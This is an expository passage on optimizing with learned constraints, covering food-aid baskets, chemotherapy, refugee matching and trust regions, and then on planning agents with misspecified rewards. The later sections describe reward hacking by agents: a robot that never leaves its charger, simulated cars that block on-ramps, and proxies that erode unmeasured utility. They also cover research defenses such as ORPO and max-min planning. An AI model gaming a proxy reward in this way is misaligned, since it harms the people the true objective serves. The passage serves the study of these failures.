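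Their test case plans food aid for Syria. The solver minimizes the cost of buying and transporting the food by choosing a daily ration from 25 foods and the routes for delivering it. The ration must meet nutritional minimums and contain exactly 5 grams of salt and 20 grams of sugar, which rules out anything like Dantzig's bouillon. It must also have a predicted palatability of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 (inedible) to 1.

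The palatability scores came from a simulator, which generated 121,589 baskets and scored each one with a formula based on suggestions from WFP experts. A basket with 384 grams of wheat, some lentils and no meat scored 0.436, and one with chickpeas and 17 grams of meat scored 0.741. Because the scores didn't come from people in Syria, the study can't show whether families would eat the baskets. But the simulator let Maragno and colleagues find the true score of any basket the solver chose, which they couldn't have done with a survey of past baskets.

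### How a trained predictor becomes constraints

Many common predictors consist of simple pieces that fit into an *integer program*, a model in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

Suppose a decision tree splits the baskets by whether they contain at least 25 grams of oil, then splits those with enough oil by whether they contain at least 10 grams of meat. In the training data, baskets with enough of both averaged 0.7, baskets with enough oil but too little meat averaged 0.45, and the rest averaged 0.3. Only the first group passes, so the learned constraint becomes two ordinary ones, oil ≥ 25 and meat ≥ 10. If several groups pass, the analyst can solve one linear program for each and keep the cheapest plan. More generally, each group gets a variable that is 0 or 1, exactly one of these variables equals 1, and a group's limits apply only when its variable is 1. Random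 forests average many trees, and boosted trees add up many small ones, so both need a set of these variables for every tree.

Each unit in the usual kind of neural network computes a weighted sum *a* of its inputs and passes on v = max(0, a). With a 0-or-1 variable z and a number M larger than the size of *a* can ever be, four linear constraints reproduce this:

v ≥ a, v ≥ 0, v ≤ a + M(1 − z), v ≤ Mz.

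If z = 1, they force v to equal *a*, and if z = 0, they force v to be 0.

The formulation then contains the predictor exactly, including its errors. In the tree example, oil and meat cost money, so the solver will tend to use exactly 25 grams of oil and 10 grams of meat. Most baskets in that group contain more of both, so the group's average of 0.7 is probably too high for a basket with only these minimum amounts.

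### Accurate on the data, wrong at the optimum

Maragno and colleagues solved the model with 100 different sets of costs for each type of predictor, then compared the predicted scores of the chosen baskets with the simulator's. The figures are mean squared errors:

| Predictor | Validation baskets | Solver's baskets | Solver's baskets inside a trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
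| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

For boosted trees, the typical error (the square root of these figures) was about 0.08 on the validation baskets and 0.5 on the solver's baskets. A solver that minimizes cost usually meets a requirement with little to spare, so most predicted scores were probably just above 0.5. An error of 0.5 then puts the true score near 0 or 1. Since the solver was minimizing cost, most of its baskets probably had true scores near 0, meaning they were inedible.

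Validation error was also a poor guide to which predictor to optimize over. In validation, the boosted trees had about an eighth of the linear regression's error. On the solver's baskets, the two had almost the same error, and only the neural network kept a clear advantage.

The last column shows the effect of a *trust region*, here a set of constraints that keep the solver's solutions close to the training data. It brought the neural network's error back to the validation level, while the boosted trees' error remained almost three times as high as in validation. The trust region also increased the average solving time for boosted trees from half a second to a minute.

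### Ways to stay near the data

The trust region in this test was the *convex hull* of the recorded baskets, which contains every weighted average of them:

x = Σλᵢxᵢ, Σλᵢ = 1, λᵢ ≥ 0.

Here xᵢ is recorded basket i and λᵢ is its weight. These constraints are linear, but they add one variable for each record.

A hull rules out more than separate limits on each variable do. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a neural network predicts a wine's score from its chemical measurements. The solver chose a wine with both high acidity and high pH, although pH normally falls as acidity rises. Each value was within its recorded range, so the bounds that Brown and Rosenthal recommend would have allowed this wine. With a trust region, the solver chose a wine similar to the recorded ones.

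Trust regions can also enforce rules that nobody has written down. Maragno and colleagues used a hull to design chemotherapy for groups of patients with stomach cancer, based on 495 groups from earlier clinical trials. In every recorded regimen, a drug that isn't included has a dose of zero, so the same is true of every regimen in the hull. The solver can also combine drugs only if an earlier trial combined them, because ones and zeros mark which drugs a regimen includes, and averaging different patterns of ones and zeros always produces a fraction somewhere. A hull of real menus would likewise have kept the vinegar, bouillon and bran out of Dantzig's diet. But a hull also excludes good plans that are unlike past ones.

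The hull doesn't fix a badly chosen constraint. When the chemotherapy model limited only an overall measure of toxicity, an estimated 71% of patient groups were within the limit for blood toxicity, compared with 81% under the treatments they actually received. Limiting each kind of toxicity separately raised the share to 82%.

A hull can also include large areas without data. Suppose every recorded basket is based on either wheat or rice. The hull then also contains baskets that are half wheat and half rice, which nobody has rated. One remedy is to sort the records into clusters, give each cluster its own hull and require the plan to lie in one of them. With 50 clusters solved in parallel, the WFP model took 89% less time to solve, and the cost rose by less than 0.25% on average.

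With many variables, a hull may be too small, because even ordinary new cases tend to fall outside it. Maragno and colleagues therefore also tried enlarging it by a margin. In a simplified version of the WFP model, true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 for margins below 0.25.

Shi and colleagues compared hulls with methods for detecting outliers. In a *nearest-neighbour* region, the plan's average distance from the closest few records must be below a limit. An *isolation forest* is a collection of trees that split the data at random values. A record in a crowded area usually takes more splits to isolate than an outlier does, so the constraint requires the plan to end up deep in every tree.

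### Convex and nonconvex trust regions

To measure the results against a known truth, Shi and colleagues used seven standard test functions with known minimums. For each function they drew ten sets of 1,000 noisy points and fitted three predictors to each set, which gave 210 cases. The solver minimized each predictor with and without a trust region, always keeping every variable within its recorded range. The table gives the average share of the gap between the unrestricted solution and the true minimum that each trust region closed:

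| Trust region | Convex? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | No | 73.0% |
| Curved boundary from an outlier detector (one-class SVM), heuristic solver | No | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 58.2% |
| Ellipsoid around the average record | Yes | 46.2% |
| Convex hull | Yes | 43.9% |
| Thin layer around the flat surface that best fits the data | Yes | 21.3% |

The three convex regions came last. These data sets had no gap in the middle, so the hull's weakness was probably at its edge. The hull extends to the most extreme record in every direction, where there are few other records. An isolation forest can cut off these sparse outer areas.

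But the test favoured tight regions, because Shi and colleagues centred each data set on the true minimum. Any constraint that keeps the solver near the middle of the data then moves it towards the right answer, even if the predictor is useless. For one function, whose minimum is 0, the linear regressions explained only about 5% of the variation. Minimizing them gave an average true value of 3,941 without a trust region and 47 with one defined by an isolation forest. The best recorded points averaged 236. With such a poor predictor, most of the improvement must have come from the region. The nearest-neighbour version had a further advantage, since it used only the 10% of records with the best outcomes.

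In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed the points around the minimum. Isolation forests still gave the best average result in 14 of the 21 combinations of function and predictor, but the remaining data surrounded the minimum.

Convexity is also less valuable here than in the earlier cases. A hull keeps a linear program convex, but a tree or neural network makes the problem nonconvex even inside a hull, so the average of two baskets that pass the palatability test may fail it. A nonconvex region adds more 0-or-1 variables to a model that already has them. In one of Shi and colleagues' sets of tests, most cases with an isolation forest took less than two seconds.

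No trust region, convex or not, helps when the predictor is wrong close to the data. In the medical dose example, the records cover every dose up to the maximum, so a convex hull or a nearest-neighbour region would allow the maximum dose, where the fitted line has its largest error.

### Requiring several predictors to agree

Another safeguard is to train several predictors on different random samples of the records and require at least a share 1 − α of them to predict that the plan meets the constraint. With 25 trees and α = 0.1, at least 23 must predict a palatability of 0.5 or more. Maragno and colleagues tested 25 trees on a sample of 1,000 baskets. Requiring all the trees to meet this threshold, instead of half, raised true palatability by 11.3% and cost by 2.5%. Predicted palatability rose by 20.8%, so almost half of the predicted improvement wasn't real.

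The rule catches errors that differ from one sample to the next. If all the predictors make the same error, as they would in the dose example, they will agree on the wrong plan.

### Conformal guarantees

In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues replace the vote with a margin based on measured errors. They use part of the data to train the predictor and a second model that estimates the size of the predictor's error for each plan. For calibration, they score each remaining record by dividing the predictor's actual error by the estimated error.

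With 200 calibration records and a target of 90%, the method uses the 181st smallest score. A new record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the probability that its score is no higher than the 181st is at least 181/201, or just over 90%. Suppose the 181st score is 1.8. For a familiar kind of basket with an estimated error of 0.05, the margin is 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.09, so the predicted palatability must be at least 0.59. For an unusual basket with an estimated error of 0.2, it must be at least 0.86.

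This argument applies only to plans drawn at random, and even then it doesn't limit the share of passing plans that are unacceptable. Ovalle and colleagues calibrate acceptable and unacceptable plans separately, so at most about 10% of unacceptable plans should pass. But with 1,000 unacceptable plans and 100 acceptable ones, about 100 unacceptable plans could pass, and they could make up half or more of the plans that pass.

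The solver's plan isn't a random draw either. To account for this, Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among truly acceptable plans, passing the test doesn't change the probability that the calibrated range contains the true value. They consider this reasonable and think some such assumption is unavoidable, but they acknowledge that it can fail if the feasible plans are concentrated where the ranges are wrong, which is where a solver that exploits errors is likely to end up.

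In tests on 100 versions of a chemical reactor design, the conformal method reached the 90% target with every type of predictor. Without it, no single predictor reached the target, and the voting rule came close only with neural networks. The conformal method's objective was about 7% worse on average than the other methods'. On a food-basket problem using 2,500 of Maragno and colleagues' baskets, only the conformal method reached 90%, and costs differed by about 1%. The palatability scores treated as true in that test came from another neural network, trained on 5,000 baskets, so the result shows agreement with that network rather than with people's tastes.

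### Low average error and false gains

A learned objective can also lead an analyst to report improvements that don't exist. Bastani and colleagues show how this can happen even when the predictor is accurate on average and has the correct form, and the analyst evaluates with fresh data.

Suppose an agency assigns refugees to city A or city B, and has sent almost everyone to B. A refugee's outcome is 10x in either city, where x measures some personal trait that averages zero. The analyst fits a model with one coefficient for x and another for x in city B only. The records, almost all from B, fix the sum of the two coefficients at 10 but barely constrain how it is split between them. The usual penalty on large coefficients, called regularization, favours an even split, because 5² + 5² is less than 10² + 0².

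The fitted model correctly predicts 10x in B, but it predicts 5x in A, which is wrong but affects few records. For someone with x = −1, it predicts −10 in B and −5 in A, so the optimizer sends everyone with a negative x to A. If x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts an average improvement of about 2 over sending everyone to B, while the true improvement is zero. A second model fitted to separate data splits the coefficient in the same way, so it predicts the same false gain.

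Bastani and colleagues then simulated a larger version, based on real US refugee placements, with 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal effect plus half a location effect. The total for all refugees is then

½ Σ(personal effects) + ½ Σ(places filled × location effect),

which doesn't depend on who goes where once every place is full. No assignment can raise employment. But after optimizing the assignment with boosted trees, the same trees predicted a gain of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had predicted gains of 22–75% with similar methods.

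The chemotherapy result is open to the same doubt. Maragno and colleagues report 11.4% longer survival, but this is the prediction of several models fitted to all the trials, including those used to choose the regimens.

The analyst can instead use only observed outcomes, by finding the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them and giving more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. This estimate avoids the bias but uses little of the data. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would enter the estimate.

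Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied this check to one of the disputed studies, which several of them had written, in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The predictor had forecast a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an actual employment rate of 33.7%. Using observed outcomes alone, they estimated a gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Most of their other estimates were statistically significant, and they conclude that false gains did not drive the original result. They suggest that regularization made their predictor understate the benefit of the best matches, the opposite of its effect in the two-city example. The estimates support their conclusion, but many of the intervals are so wide that the true gain could be much smaller than the forecast.

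### Relearning during the search

The predictor needs to be accurate only for the plans the solver considers. Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, therefore fit a new, simpler predictor at every step, using only the records closest to the current plan. Their method then finds the best plan within the convex hull of those records, moves to it and repeats.

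On a food-basket problem with 5,000 records, ten steps with small decision trees led to the same basket, almost to the fourth decimal place, as a neural network fitted to all the data. The models in those steps were much smaller, with about 640 to 1,240 variables instead of 5,091, mostly because each hull needed fewer weights. But two such different predictors are unlikely to agree this closely if palatability determined the choice. The other constraints more likely determined it, in which case the test is weak evidence of how well either method handles palatability.

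Another test used 100 noisy points from a steeply curved function. A single polynomial fitted to all of them led the solver to a plan that violated the true constraint by about 32,000. The local fits did far better, and those with small test errors were usually close to the truth, but only 6 of the 30 plans along the way met the true constraint. Öztekin and colleagues don't mention a trust region for the single polynomial, so the local method's hulls may account for part of the difference. They also note that the final plan is hard to judge when the true constraint is unknown, and their method doesn't certify that the plan is feasible.

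### Checking each step against the true system

Trust-region methods in nonlinear optimization, which are older than constraint learning, measure the real outcome after each step. The solver uses a model that is accurate near the current plan and may move only a limited distance from that plan. The analyst then tries the new plan on the true system and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the two agree, the analyst accepts the new plan and may increase the distance limit. Otherwise, the solver returns to the old plan and the limit shrinks.

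In the dose example, suppose the current dose is 90% of the maximum, with a true outcome of 90.9. The fitted line predicts that raising the dose to the maximum will add about 10. In a trial, the outcome drops to 0 instead, so the method rejects the step and tries one half as long. At 95%, the line predicts a gain of 5.0 and the actual gain is 5.1, so the method accepts the step. One measurement at the dose the solver chose reveals an error that remained in the fitted line even with unlimited data.

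This safeguard can be used on nonconvex problems, although it may then stop at a local optimum. It requires access to the true system at every step. Ovalle and colleagues add that such methods typically assume noise-free measurements and a smooth learned function, which rules out decision trees. These conditions are realistic when the true system is a slow but accurate computer simulation. For food aid, however, each check would mean giving families a new basket and asking whether they ate it. For chemotherapy, it would mean treating patients, some of them with a plan that fails.

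When checking every step is impossible, a randomized trial can test the method as a whole. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial from Switzerland. Between 2020 and 2023, the government gave 2,000 refugee cases either an algorithm's recommendation of a canton or a random one, under identical quotas. Over three years, adults in the random group were employed for 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 10%. This relative gain was smaller than the 22–75% predicted in the earlier studies. The Swiss tool had to work within tight quotas and had no data on education or work experience, which may explain part of the difference.

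The trial also showed when the predictions failed. The algorithm consistently placed refugees in cantons it ranked highly for them. For those who arrived during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, a higher rank among the top cantons made almost no difference to employment. For those who arrived in 2022 and 2023, higher-ranked cantons led to more work, and the gain rose to 3.9 points. The operators retrained the tool about every three months, but the outcome it predicted takes three years to observe, so complete results for the pandemic arrivals came too late to correct their placements.

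## Planning agents with a wrong reward function

The Swiss tool placed each refugee once, but a traffic controller, an insulin pump or a mobile robot makes a long series of decisions, and each decision affects which situations come next. The standard model for such problems, the *Markov decision process*, lists the possible *states* of the world and the *actions* available. For each state and action, it gives a *reward* and the probability of each next state. A *policy* is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its value and the discount factor γ is below 1.

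The reward function is the objective of this model, and a designer writes it by hand or fits it to data. A small error in it can do great harm because the agent may collect the wrong reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case. In a similar example, suppose a robot earns 100 for each delivery and a delivery takes 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the designer adds a reward of 5 for every step at the charger, since a charged robot can deliver more, the robot earns the most by never leaving the charger.

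### Planning as a linear program

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. A sound machine can run slowly, which earns 6 and keeps it sound, or fast, which earns 10 and leaves it worn. A worn machine needs a repair, which earns nothing and makes it sound again. The machine starts sound, and γ is 0.9. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the expected numbers of slow runs, fast runs and repairs, with each one discounted like a reward. The planning problem is then a linear program:

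maximize 6x₁ + 10x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.9(x₁ + x₃), x₃ = 0.9x₂, x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0

The first equation counts visits to the sound state. There is one visit at the start, and every slow run or repair leads to another visit one step later. The second equation does the same for the worn state. Always running slowly earns 60 and always running fast earns 52.6, so the solver selects running slowly. If someone enters the reward for a fast run as 12 instead of 10, the solver switches to always running fast. It then forecasts a return of 63.2, but the true return is 52.6.

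In general, the variable μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. These numbers make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. They must be zero or more and satisfy one flow equation for each state s′:

Σ μ(s′, a) over all actions a = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) over all pairs (s, a),

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities and P the transition probabilities. The total reward is Σ μ(s, a)R(s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that every policy corresponds to a point in this feasible set, even if it bases its actions on the whole history. In the other direction, dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s turns any point into a policy. The corners are the policies that never randomize.

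The set of occupancy measures is convex, and the total reward is linear in them. These properties don't help a planner who searches over action probabilities directly, because the return then contains products of probabilities from different steps and is generally not concave. In the example, always running the machine fast gives 5.26 fast runs. Running it fast on half of its visits to the sound state gives 3.45, which is more than half of 5.26. To get exactly half, or 2.63, the operator has to run it fast on 34% of those visits.

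### Planning against several rewards

If the designer isn't sure which of several reward functions is right, the planner can maximize the return under the worst of them:

maximize t
subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a) for every candidate reward Rᵢ, and the flow equations.

This is the usual robust counterpart of a model with an uncertain objective. It is still a linear program if the list of possible reward functions is finite. These functions can link the rewards of different states in any way, because a wrong reward doesn't change how often the policy visits a state.

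Suppose plan A earns 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second, while plan B earns 0 under the first and 8 under the second. Either plan alone guarantees only 0. If the agent follows A with weight w and B with weight 1 − w, it earns 10w under the first reward and 8(1 − w) under the second. These are equal at w = 4/9, where the agent earns about 4.4 under both rewards. No plan can guarantee more. With weights of 4/9 on the first reward and 5/9 on the second, A averages 10 × 4/9 and B averages 8 × 5/9, which are both about 4.4. Every mixture therefore has the same average, and the lower of its two returns can't exceed that.

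The guarantee holds only on average over the agent's own randomization, so an agent that picks one plan at random and follows it to the end will earn 0 in about half of all cases. If the two rewards are equally likely, the mixture also earns 0.6 less on average than plan A, which earns 5.

The worst case also depends on where zero is set for each reward. Adding 10 to every plan's return under the second reward doesn't change which plan is best under that reward. But A then earns 10 under both rewards, while B earns 0 or 18, so the best guarantee now comes from A alone. A max-min planner therefore needs a common reference point for its rewards.

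### Inferring what the designer meant

Someone has to supply the list of rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer it from the proxy and the environment for which the designer wrote it. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in that environment. The probability of choosing a proxy is proportional to

exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

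where β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns the designer's choice into a distribution over true rewards.

For example, a designer chooses between a proxy that penalizes driving on grass and one that ignores grass. If grass is bad, the penalty leads to a route worth 5, and ignoring grass leads to one worth 2. If grass is harmless, the values are 4 and 5, because avoiding grass takes a detour. With β = 1, the designer picks the penalty with probability 95% in the first case and 27% in the second. A robot that starts with even odds and receives the penalty should be 78% sure that grass is bad. If the training map has no lava, however, penalizing lava changes no route there. The lack of a lava penalty is then no evidence that lava is safe, so the robot's belief about lava does not change.

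The robot draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried choosing the worst reward for the whole route, which requires a linear program, and choosing it separately at each step, which reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The stepwise version is more cautious, but it also worked more reliably. With a small sample, it needs one reward that penalizes lava and perhaps another that penalizes grass, while the whole-route version needs a single reward that penalizes everything bad. They had the most success using the average behaviour in training as a reference point.

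In small grid worlds where the robot could recognize each type of terrain, the method reliably avoided lava that the designer had forgotten. It did worse when the proxy reward was based on labels from a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. Those labels were a nonlinear function of the robot's raw observations, but the robot considered only rewards that were linear in those observations.

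The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. And the method can't be expected to work unless its initial distribution gives some weight to a reward close to the true one, which is also true of a follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are linear in a list of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no such reward would describe the designer's wishes well.

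### Correlated proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it tracks what they want in behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalize this using a *reference policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs the reference policy visits, weighted by frequency. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

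In one test, self-driving cars join a highway among human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed is associated with shorter journeys, so speed is a correlated proxy. The policy trained on speed blocks the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely but means the cars on the ramps never arrive.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalizes a policy for visiting state-action pairs at different frequencies than the reference policy does. In the traffic test, the reference policy's true reward was −2,280. A policy trained on the proxy reward alone got −57,380, while one trained with ORPO got −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. But they report the result for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't have picked it that way.

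A more common penalty compares the actions that two policies take in each state. This can miss small differences that add up over time. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In the glucose test, policies trained with action penalties did slightly worse than the reference policy, and those trained with ORPO did much better.

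Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply robust optimization to the same definition in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over these functions. They find the worst reward function with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter derivation gives the same formula.

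Let μ₀ and μ be the occupancy measures of the reference policy and the new policy, each rescaled to add up to 1, and let L be the ratio μ/μ₀ for each pair. Rescale the proxy to a function y with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and rescale the true reward R in the same way. Then

R = r·y + √(1 − r²)·z,

where z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with y. The reference policy now earns 0 under every reward in the set, which provides the common reference point. Let g be the average of y under the new policy. An imaginary adversary who picks the true reward controls only z. The most harmful z is low where the new policy goes more often than before, after allowing for the part of the change that y explains. The new policy's worst-case return is

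r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²),

where χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. It measures how far the visit frequencies have moved. If they move exactly in proportion to the proxy, χ² equals g², the penalty vanishes and the policy is sure to gain.

The formula gives an improvement on the reference policy only if g is greater than √(1 − r²)·√χ². If r = 0.6, the first factor is 0.8. A policy that raises the frequency of one half of ordinary situations from 50% to 60% has a χ² of 0.04, so g has to exceed 0.16. If the reference policy blocks a ramp one time in a thousand and the new policy does so a quarter of the time, χ² is about 62, so the average proxy has to rise by more than 6.3 standard deviations.

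Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is positive under exactly the same condition, so both methods certify the same policies as improvements, but they guarantee improvements of different sizes. For the policy with a χ² of 0.04 and a g of 0.18, the exact worst case is an improvement of 0.038 standard deviations, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.033.

If the new policy visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the reward there, and the worst case is unbounded. The method therefore keeps the agent within the region the reference policy covers, much as a trust region keeps a solver near its data.

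Liu and colleagues also offer a linear variant, in which the true reward must be a nonnegative weighted sum of known features. This gives the adversary less freedom and shows which weights would do the most harm.

### Results with neural policies

When the world is small enough to list every state, this max-min problem is convex. The square root in the penalty is the length of a vector that depends linearly on the occupancy measure, so the robust counterpart is a conic quadratic program, as it is for an ellipsoid. But the program needs a variable for every pair of state and action, and a world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has over a trillion states. Liu and colleagues instead represent the policy as a neural network, which makes the search nonconvex, and improve it in small steps. They estimate the ratio L by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

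They tested the method in five environments taken from earlier work. In the traffic test, the proxy uses speed in place of journey time. In a simulated epidemic, it leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and in the glucose test it measures the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health. In a grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but also scores for standing at a sprinkler. In the last test, a small model's scores for chatbot answers replace those of a larger one. The table gives the true reward in its original units, and the worst case in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0:

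| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

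In all five environments, the max-min policies had a better worst case than ORPO and earned more true reward than the reference policy. ORPO earned more true reward than max-min in three of them. In the epidemic test, ORPO fell below the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking. That result depended on tuning, since ORPO reached −11.45 at another penalty strength.

However, every worst case in the table is negative. The reference policy scores 0 by definition, so a perfect search would never return a policy with a negative worst case. In the traffic, epidemic and glucose tests, training started from the reference policy and ended with a weaker guarantee. The true rewards suggest that the penalty helps in practice, but the guarantee for the traffic policy is only that it is no more than 268 standard deviations worse than ordinary driving.

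The linear variant did achieve positive guarantees of 0.20 in the traffic test and 0.65 in the epidemic test when the adversary could use only the proxy's features. The guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could use the features of the true reward, which include journey time and political cost. The linear variant had a better true reward than the general version in both tests, at −675 for traffic and −9.9 for the epidemic.

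Part of the gap between ORPO and max-min comes from the second network. In the original version of ORPO, the network's error in the traffic test stayed at about 1.4, the same as random guessing. Liu and colleagues trained the network for longer and reran ORPO. The worst case improved from −19,600 to −13,500 in the traffic test and reached −1.09 in the tomato test, which is better than max-min. Those figures leave out pairs that the reference policy never visited. The max-min policy visited such pairs less often, so it does better than ORPO only if each pair could lower the reward by more than about 13,000 standard deviations. The longer training raised the total computing time for the glucose test from 7 hours to 37.

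The results depend heavily on the correlation r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r in four of the environments, and in 23 of these 36 runs the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. Many of the failures occurred at low values of r, where the penalty is strongest and the best policy should stay close to the reference policy, so the search probably failed to find the best policy. They chose the r with the best worst-case return, but a higher r usually makes the worst case look better because it restricts the adversary more.

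It is sounder to obtain the true reward for a sample of pairs and estimate r from them. With 100 independent pairs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimizing the largest regret over all values of r. Other limits they list include that the proxy, the reference policy and r stay fixed during training, and that choosing useful features can take expert knowledge, as it would for glucose. If the set contains more complex rewards, such as neural networks, there may no longer be a formula for the worst one.

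### Uncertain dynamics

The linear program no longer helps when the transition probabilities are uncertain as well as the reward, because those probabilities appear in the flow equations and determine which occupancy measures are possible. As with "supply equals demand", no fixed occupancy measure can satisfy the equations for every possible value of their data.

Solving a *robust Markov decision process* instead means finding the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of possible transition probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this is NP-hard in general, even when the set is convex. Even finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a proof of this that uses a model with only one action, and therefore only one possible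 policy.

The problem becomes tractable if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the errors for different pairs of state and action are unrelated. The planner can then work out the value v(s) of each state from the values of the states that may follow:

v(s) = highest over a of [lowest over p of Σ p(s′)(R(s, a) + γv(s′))],

where p ranges over the possible transition probabilities for that pair. Repeating this calculation for all states brings the values ever closer to the solution. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes a weaker condition that is also tractable, under which errors may be linked within a state but not between states. The best policy may then have to randomize.

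Rectangular sets can be very conservative. Suppose a truck must cross three mountain passes. Each has an estimated 90% chance of being open, but the true chance could be as low as 70%. A rectangular set lets all three estimates be wrong at once, so the truck's worst-case chance of getting through is 34%. If at most one estimate can be wrong, the worst-case chance is 57%. But limiting the number of errors, as a budget does in a linear program, links the passes, so the set is no longer rectangular. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) propose letting all transition probabilities depend on a few common factors, such as the weather.

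### Attributes the reward leaves out

All these guarantees require the true reward to be in the set. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent with a single proxy that leaves out something people care about.

In their model, the world has several attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. Raising any attribute also uses more of a limited resource, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent optimizes it fully. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

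This need not be harmful. Suppose utility is x + y, the limit is x + y ≤ 0, and the proxy is x. However far y falls, x rises by the same amount, so utility stays at 0. The theorem therefore also requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility to u or below, however low u is, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some proxy and some path allow full optimization without this loss.

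The proof uses the same exchange. In the state with the highest proxy value among those with a utility of at least u, lowering the omitted attribute slightly frees resources that raise the proxy further. The best state for the proxy must therefore have a utility below u.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. With the same limit, x + y ≤ 0, x could be worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ and y could be worth 1 − 2⁻ʸ, so that both are worth 0 at the start. If y can't fall below −1, maximizing x gives a total utility of −0.5. If y can fall to −10, the total is about −1,022. A lower limit on y works like Dantzig's cap on bouillon, and setting one requires knowing that y matters.

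Optimizing a wrong reward function may improve outcomes before it harms them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4. As the system raises the first two equally, utility climbs from 18.8 to 20, when all four equal 5, then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with others that propose limiting how strongly a system optimizes. Stopping when utility peaks would work here, but the designer would have to measure diversity and community well-being to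 recognize the peak.

Max-min planning can help if some reward in the set includes the omitted attribute. Liu and colleagues' general set contains every suitably correlated function of state and action, so it covers an omitted cost as long as the state records it. The linear variant covers only the listed features, so its guarantee in the epidemic test disappeared once political cost was listed.

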